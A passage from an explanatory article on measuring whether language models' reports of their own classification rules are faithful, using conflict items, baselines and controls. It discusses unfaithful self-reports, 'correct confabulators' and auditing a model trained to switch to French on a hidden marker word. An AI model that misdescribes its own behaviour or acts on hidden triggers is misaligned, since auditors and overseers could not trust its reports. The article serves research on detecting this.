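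If an irrelevant property appeared in more than 60% of the texts, Spangher and colleagues divided the dataset by that property and compared texts within each group. If it was easy to delete, such as a signature or a web link, they deleted it. Otherwise, they estimated how much of a model's score the property could explain and subtracted that amount.

Subtraction helps little with a planted-rule dataset because it corrects only the analysis. A model trained on the leaky reviews may already have learned the wrong rule, and its report may describe that rule. It is better to balance the property within the cells, remove it from both labels, or rewrite the affected seeds using the same process for A's and B's, and then retrain any models trained on the old reviews.

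Deleting the reviews that the baseline gets right is quicker but risky, because the remaining reviews may still contain leaks that a language model can use. Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about SWAG, another benchmark built to be hard for simple classifiers. BERT then solved it easily.

After each repair, the experimenter should rerun all the baselines, since fixing one leak can expose or create another. Repeated repairs also tune the dataset to pass those particular baselines, so it helps to hold back one kind of classifier, such as one based on a different embedding model, for a single final check. The published result should include that classifier's accuracy and standard error. If its accuracy is 52% with a standard error of 1.6 points, the difference from chance isn't significant, but the dataset could still have a leak that lets the classifier predict the label correctly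 55% of the time.

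## Testing the report against what the model does

A dataset can pass every baseline and still contain a leak that nobody thought of. The experimenter therefore has to use the model's labels to work out which rule it follows before judging whether its report is true.

### Conflict items

The conflict items introduced earlier, short reviews with a price and long reviews without one, can show which rule a model follows. A model that follows price will label the short reviews A and the long ones B, while a model that follows length will do the opposite.

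Ordinary test items can fail to reveal this difference. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 79 small language models that learned to turn statements into questions, such as "The boy can swim" into "Can the boy swim?" Two rules fitted every training sentence. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. All 79 models were perfect on sentences where both rules give the same question. On sentences where the rules differ, like "The boy who is tall can swim", the models split into two groups, one for each rule.

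Suppose the experimenter trains a model on the raw reviews and then has it label 400 new ones, 100 of each kind. These are the illustrative shares that it labels A:

| | States a price | No price |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 98% | 84% |
| Short | 18% | 3% |

For reviews of the same length, stating a price raises the share of A's by

((98 − 84) + (18 − 3)) / 2 = 14.5 percentage points

For reviews with the same price status, being long raises it by

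((98 − 18) + (84 − 3)) / 2 = 80.5 percentage points

The model mostly follows length, although the price has some influence. It would still label about 93% of the raw reviews correctly, because only 5% of them are conflict items.

The test needs both kinds of conflict item: short reviews with a price and long reviews without one. A model that always answers A would seem to follow price if tested only on the first kind, and length if tested only on the second.

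Each rival rule also needs its own conflict items. A review that says "cost me forty euros" can distinguish a model that detects prices from one that detects dollar signs, but not from one that relies on length. A crossed dataset already includes short reviews with a price in the training data, so a model that labels nearly all new reviews correctly can't be relying on length. The experimenter can then concentrate on proxies and anything the baselines flagged.

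### Grading a report by its predictions

If a report is faithful, someone who knows only the report should be able to predict the model's labels. The experimenter can grade it like this:

1. Ask the model for its rule.
2. Give the answer to a person or another model that knows neither the planted rule nor the labels, and have them label the conflict items by following it.
3. Count how often their labels match the model's.

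If R(x) is the label that the report implies for review x, and M(x) is the label the model gave, then

score = (number of conflict items with R(x) = M(x)) / (number of conflict items)

An item that the report doesn't settle counts as half a match. For the model above, "A reviews state a price" matches 18 of the short reviews and 16 of the long ones, or 34 out of 200. These are the results for three possible reports:

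| Report | Graded against the planted rule | Match on raw reviews | Match on conflict items |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A reviews state a price" | Correct | 93% | 17% |
| "A reviews are longer" | Wrong | 97% | 83% |
| "A reviews are long and state a price" | Wrong | 95% | 49% |

Only one of the three reports passes when graded against the planted rule, and it is the worst description of what this model does. The three reports score almost the same when graded against the model's behaviour on the raw reviews, but on the conflict items their scores differ by far more than the standard error, which is about 2.7 points for a score of 83%.

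The length report scores below 100% because the model sometimes departs from length. It does so on 17% of the conflict items but on only 2% or 3% of the others, so the price must sometimes override length. "Mostly length, but a price also counts" would be a better description. An either-or rule can't express that, which is one reason to ask for weights.

Random errors also limit the score. If a model follows a rule but gives the wrong label with probability e, two independent runs on the same review agree with probability

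(1 − e)² + e²

If they agree 82% of the time, e is 10%, and even a perfect report would score only about 90%. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, this check requires slightly different wordings. There may also be no accurate report to give. Loo and colleagues point out that a model might classify well using a complicated function that nobody could put into words, just as people learn patterns they can't state.

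### ArticulateRules

The best-known benchmark for this kind of test is ArticulateRules. Sherburn and colleagues published it in 2024 and tested models from 2023 and earlier. It has 29 types of rule, such as "contains a digit" and "words are in alphabetical order". Each input is a string of five words or digits, labelled True or False. The prompt tells the model that the pattern is very simple and explainable in plain English, a hint that many experiments with natural text leave out. Sherburn and colleagues found that a person could work out even the hardest rule from 16 examples.

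Fifteen kinds of altered input tested which rule a model was following. If the rule is "contains the word 'paris'", a string with "parisian" shows whether the model responds to the whole word or only to the letters. If the rule is "starts with the word 'bush'", a string that starts with "shrub" shows whether the model responds to the word itself or to its meaning. Other alterations add spaces inside a word, change its case, or insert an instruction to label the input True.

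Altered inputs work like conflict items and have the same limit. A model that labels all of them correctly might still be using the rule "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", because nobody would think to test the second word. Sherburn and colleagues therefore aimed only to show that a model's labels were close to the planted rule.

For each model, they chose the three rules that it labelled best with the examples in its prompt, then asked it to state them:

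| Model | Ordinary inputs labelled correctly | Altered inputs labelled correctly | Rules stated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 72% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 7% |
| Curie, a smaller GPT-3 | 94% | 76% | 1% |

GPT-3 labelled almost as well as GPT-4 but could hardly ever state the rule, so accurate labelling is weak evidence that a model can explain how it labels. GPT-4's 72% is an average over the three rules it labelled best, and it would probably have done worse on the other 26.

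The fine-tuned GPT-3 labelled over 90% of inputs correctly but scored 0% at stating its ten rules. After training on correct explanations of the other rules, it still scored 0% on seven of the ten, and its best score was 40%. It may not have quite learned the planted rules, and the rules it followed instead may have been too inconsistent to state in a sentence. When Sherburn and colleagues left one kind of alteration out of training and tested the model on it, accuracy exceeded 90% on only six of the ten rules when the alteration was inserted spaces, and on only three when it was Markdown formatting.

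Sherburn and colleagues would also have accepted an accurate alternative to the planted rule, but found none in the answers they read, which included 200 of the 480 that models gave with examples in the prompt. They checked whether each wrong answer contradicted the examples. Strictly, they should have compared the answers with the model's labels, since a faithful report of a slightly wrong rule would also contradict a few examples. But such reports can't have been common among models that labelled so accurately.

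Sherburn and colleagues call success on the benchmark necessary but not sufficient for faithful self-explanation. A model that follows a simple rule and can explain itself should be able to state the rule, so failure is evidence against faithful self-explanation. But GPT-4 had 64 labelled examples in its context when it answered, so it could have stated the right rule because that was the most likely continuation of the text, without drawing on whatever had produced its own labels.

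Nobody seems to have published ArticulateRules scores for current models. These rules would probably be much easier for them, but a higher score still wouldn't show how the model arrived at its answer.

### A control for each false route

A correct report can come from a guess, from the wording of the options or from the examples. Each of these controls can exclude some explanations but not others:

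| Control | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the rule without showing examples | The model guesses a likely rule | It works out the rule from the examples |
| Give the examples to a second model that did no labelling | Any good reader could state the rule from the examples | The first model is simply a better reader |
| Offer the confounds as answer options | The model picks the planted rule because no option describes its own | It picks the option that best fits the examples |
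| Shuffle the labels | The texts suggest the rule whatever their labels | It works out the rule from correctly labelled examples |
| Plant a rule that common sense can't supply | Common sense supplies the rule | It works out the rule from the examples |

The result of the guessing control can be subtracted. Let g be the share of answers that name the planted rule by guessing, and p the share that name it in the experiment. If every answer is either a guess or based on some information about the rule, the informed share is

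(p − g) / (1 − g)

In the earlier example, 67 of 100 models reported price. If 12% would name price without seeing any examples (an illustrative figure), the informed share is (0.67 − 0.12)/(1 − 0.12), or about 63%. Some of those informed answers may still be false, because a model that sorts by length can learn from the examples that price also separates the groups.

Shuffled labels usually give a better estimate of g, because a model that has just read 16 reviews with prices may mention price even if the letters mean nothing. If 25% of answers name price after shuffling, the informed share falls to 0.42/0.75 = 56%. In a prompt, the experimenter should choose the shuffle so that exactly half of the reviews with a price have the label A, since a random shuffle often leaves a noticeable correlation between label and price. Relabelling the same texts by length is also useful, because a model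 that learns the new labels but still reports price is not describing those labels.

A model that sorts by length can still choose price over the option "A reviews are longer" if it compares the options with the examples, because price fits them slightly better.

### Weights that common sense can't supply

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices that followed randomly generated weights. After fine-tuning, the weights behind the models' choices correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The weights the models reported correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports had almost no correlation with the weights behind their choices.

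That comparison is still necessary when the weights are random. Fine-tuning is never complete, so a model may keep some of its original preference for high ceilings. That preference could influence both its choices and its reports, making them agree for a reason unrelated to the planted weights. The near-zero correlations before fine-tuning show that this effect was small.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the weights of half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result for people, which is about 0.80. They used the planted weights as the training answers instead of the weights the models had learned, because the differences between the two probably reflected common sense, and rewarding models for reporting those differences might have taught them to guess. This choice was reasonable here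 because the planted and learned weights were so similar, but it would be a poor one for models trained on the raw reviews.

The training also improved reports about decision-makers the models had never been trained on, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because nobody had trained random weights into the models for these decision-makers. A model could therefore improve just by getting better at guessing what most people want, for example in a breakfast cereal.

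Atkinson and colleagues found a sign of this problem before any fine-tuning. All but the smallest of their Qwen3 models already reported their weights better than chance. The researchers hypothesize that common sense guides both the choices and the reports. Once training replaced the common-sense weights with random ones, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well, but their reports became negatively correlated with their choices. The researchers can't explain why. An experimenter who tested only natural preferences would have credited these models with some self-knowledge.

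### Predictors that never consult the model

Another way to judge a report is to ask how well someone could predict the behaviour without it. In a 1977 psychology study, Nisbett and Wilson had outside observers guess the reasons people gave for their own behaviour, and the observers did as well as the people themselves. The forum post *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson's ...* criticizes research on language models for often citing this result but leaving out the observers.

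Blandfort and Pawar included several kinds of observer when they tested how well models predict their own behaviour. They compared these predictions:

| Prediction based on | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's own report, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own prediction, given its past behaviour | 0.19 |
| Another model's prediction, given the same past behaviour | 0.28 |
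| The average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The best predictor did not use the model. The models also did not seem to have an advantage in using their own records, since the other model, Claude Sonnet 4, used them better.

Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions with the behaviour of every model. The predictions made with the exact test questions had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. After accounting for the average behaviour of other models, these predictions still had a small partial correlation with the model's own behaviour (0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.20), so they may reflect some self-knowledge. But part of that remaining correlation may also come from reading the questions well.

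The study also provides some of the best evidence on recent models. It includes Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose self-reports were no more accurate than those of smaller models on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison. The difference was 0.02 (interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement is possible.

These were natural habits, and models share many of them. On ordinary test questions, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model, so a model's self-report had almost nothing unique to that model to describe. A randomly planted rule avoids this problem because other models haven't learned it, so their average behaviour can't predict it.

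A predictor that uses only how often each answer occurs can be quite accurate. Agarwal compared such a base-rate predictor with the recipe model's account of which ingredients it would use. Heavy cream was missing from 94% of the recipes and garlic from only 19%, so always predicting no cream was right 94% of the time and always predicting garlic was right 81% of the time. Over all five ingredients, the predictor was right 77.4% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the model's own account. The account made about 46% fewer errors than the predictor, a much smaller improvement than a comparison with a 50% baseline would suggest.

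Some of the remaining advantage may come from ordinary knowledge of cooking. A Scandinavian salmon dish would contain no soy sauce even if the model hadn't been trained to avoid it, and Agarwal acknowledges that the measure can't distinguish this from trained avoidance. It is also puzzling that garlic was missing only 19% of the time, since the trained model left out all five ingredients in about 90% of dishes. The recipes in this comparison may have come from a different version of the model, in which case 87.8% is weak evidence that the trained model could identify the ingredients it was avoiding.

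The review experiment needs the same baseline. If a model answers A to 80% of the conflict items, a report that implies A for every review scores 80%. Weighting the two labels equally lowers that score to 50%.

### The right behaviour under an invented condition

A report can correctly describe what a model does but be wrong about when the model does it. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a separate reporting add-on for each model they audited, using that model's own training data. One of the models answered in French whenever a rare marker word appeared in the prompt, and reports such as "I switch to French" were counted as correct. But many of the reports counted as correct, from this add-on and the one by Shenoy and colleagues, gave a false condition for the switch, such as the user greeting the model in Spanish. Kutsyk and Zieliński mention this as a limitation but don't count how often it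 happened.

For a planted labelling rule, the only thing to report is the condition under which the model answers A. Everyone already knows that the model answers A or B, so scoring only the behaviour described in the report would accept any report. Invented conditions are easy to test with conflict items, which here are a Spanish greeting without the marker word and the marker word without a greeting.

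The way the answers are counted matters too. The new add-on had an average hit rate of 66% over seven planted behaviours and one control, compared with 39% for the older one. A prompt counted as a hit if any of five answers described the behaviour. If each answer is right with probability q, independently of the others, the hit rate is

1 − (1 − q)⁵

If each of five answers independently has about a 19% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is about 66%. An auditor who reads all five might find one true report among several false ones and not know which to believe. For the review experiment, scoring every answer and reporting the average is better.

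### When the examples stay in the prompt

None of these controls can exclude the possibility that the model inferred the rule from the examples if they are still in context when it reports. Deleting the examples before asking doesn't help, because no information about the rule remains without them. Keeping the model's own labels in context only adds more examples from which it could infer the rule.

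A copy of the same model isn't a useful control here either. If the labelling and the report take place in separate conversations, the copy receives the same prompt and should give the same report. The control has to be a different model, which may be better or worse at finding rules. If that model states the rule as often as the original does, the original's report is not evidence of self-knowledge. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies this standard to reports of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, and objects that a third party could make the same judgement through prompting.

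The experimenter can also give several models the same examples and score each model's report against its own labels and the other models' labels, as Blandfort and Pawar did with predictions. If some models follow price and others follow length, reports based on self-knowledge should match a model's own labels better than the others'. If all of these models report price, the reports probably describe the examples.

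Examples can change what models say about themselves. *Counterfactual Self-Reports Are Not Well-Posed* (2026) tested three open models with questions about the effect of a particular intervention. Changing only the demonstrations in the prompt, and not the intervention, changed which mechanism the models described.

### Self-knowledge or a good inference?

Researchers disagree about what a fine-tuned model's report of its rule means, even when the model gives the report in a fresh conversation, the report predicts the model's labels on conflict items, and the model couldn't guess the rule before training.

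Plunkett and colleagues argue that accurate reports of random weights must reflect what they call behavioural self-awareness, because neither common sense nor the conversation supplies the weights. They take no position on whether the models introspect. Kutsyk and Zieliński's results offer some support for the self-awareness view. They trained their reporting add-on at five points while a model was learning to switch to French, using the same data each time. The hit rate was at most 8% at the two points before the model had properly learned the behaviour, and above 50% at the three later points. If the reports had only reflected the add-on's training data, they should have been about as accurate at every point.

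On the other view, training can produce an accurate report without any self-knowledge. Morris and Plunkett (2025), who both worked on *Self-Interpretability*, call this causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Training on the reviews might teach a model to answer A when it sees a price and, separately, make it more likely to say "price" when asked about A. The report would be true, but it wouldn't depend on how the model labels. Betley and colleagues had raised the same doubt about their risk-seeking models. Morris and Plunkett know of only one kind of experiment that rules out causal bypassing, in which researchers inject a concept into a model's internal activity. Even that is less certain now, because Singh and colleagues found false reports of injections.

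If the data are clean, both views predict that the model will report "price". Their predictions differ when the data contain a confound, such as length. A model that only infers the rule from its training data will report "price" even if it sorts by length, and auditors most need to catch models whose reports and behavior differ in this way.

This suggests using confounded data on purpose. Retraining on the same data sometimes changes which attribute a model learns, so the experimenter can train many models on the raw reviews and use conflict items to sort the models by the rule they follow. In the earlier illustrative table, 34 of the 40 models that followed price reported price (85%), compared with 33 of the 60 that followed length (55%). The 30-point difference has a standard error of about 9 points. All 100 models saw the same reviews, so inference from the data alone can't explain the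 difference. The reports must contain some information about each model's behaviour, even though most of the models that followed length gave a false report.

A model's labels and its reports could still share a common cause, such as an accident early in training that made the model more sensitive to length. To test this, researchers have to look inside the model or change it. Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models. In each pair, one model gave faithful reports about a decision-maker and the other gave unfaithful reports about the same one. They measured which parts of the fine-tuned additions mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, on a scale where 1 means identical.

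They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect, which is fairly good evidence that their choices and reports rely on some of the same parts. But every faithful model was built on a later stage of training than its unfaithful partner, so this comparison alone can't separate faithfulness from longer training. The researchers avoided this problem in another comparison, between decision-makers within a single model. The two groups' similarity scores also overlapped, so a low score can't identify an individual model as unfaithful. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model with accurate reports and a low score might be a "correct confabulator", one that describes its behaviour correctly without drawing on the process that produced it.
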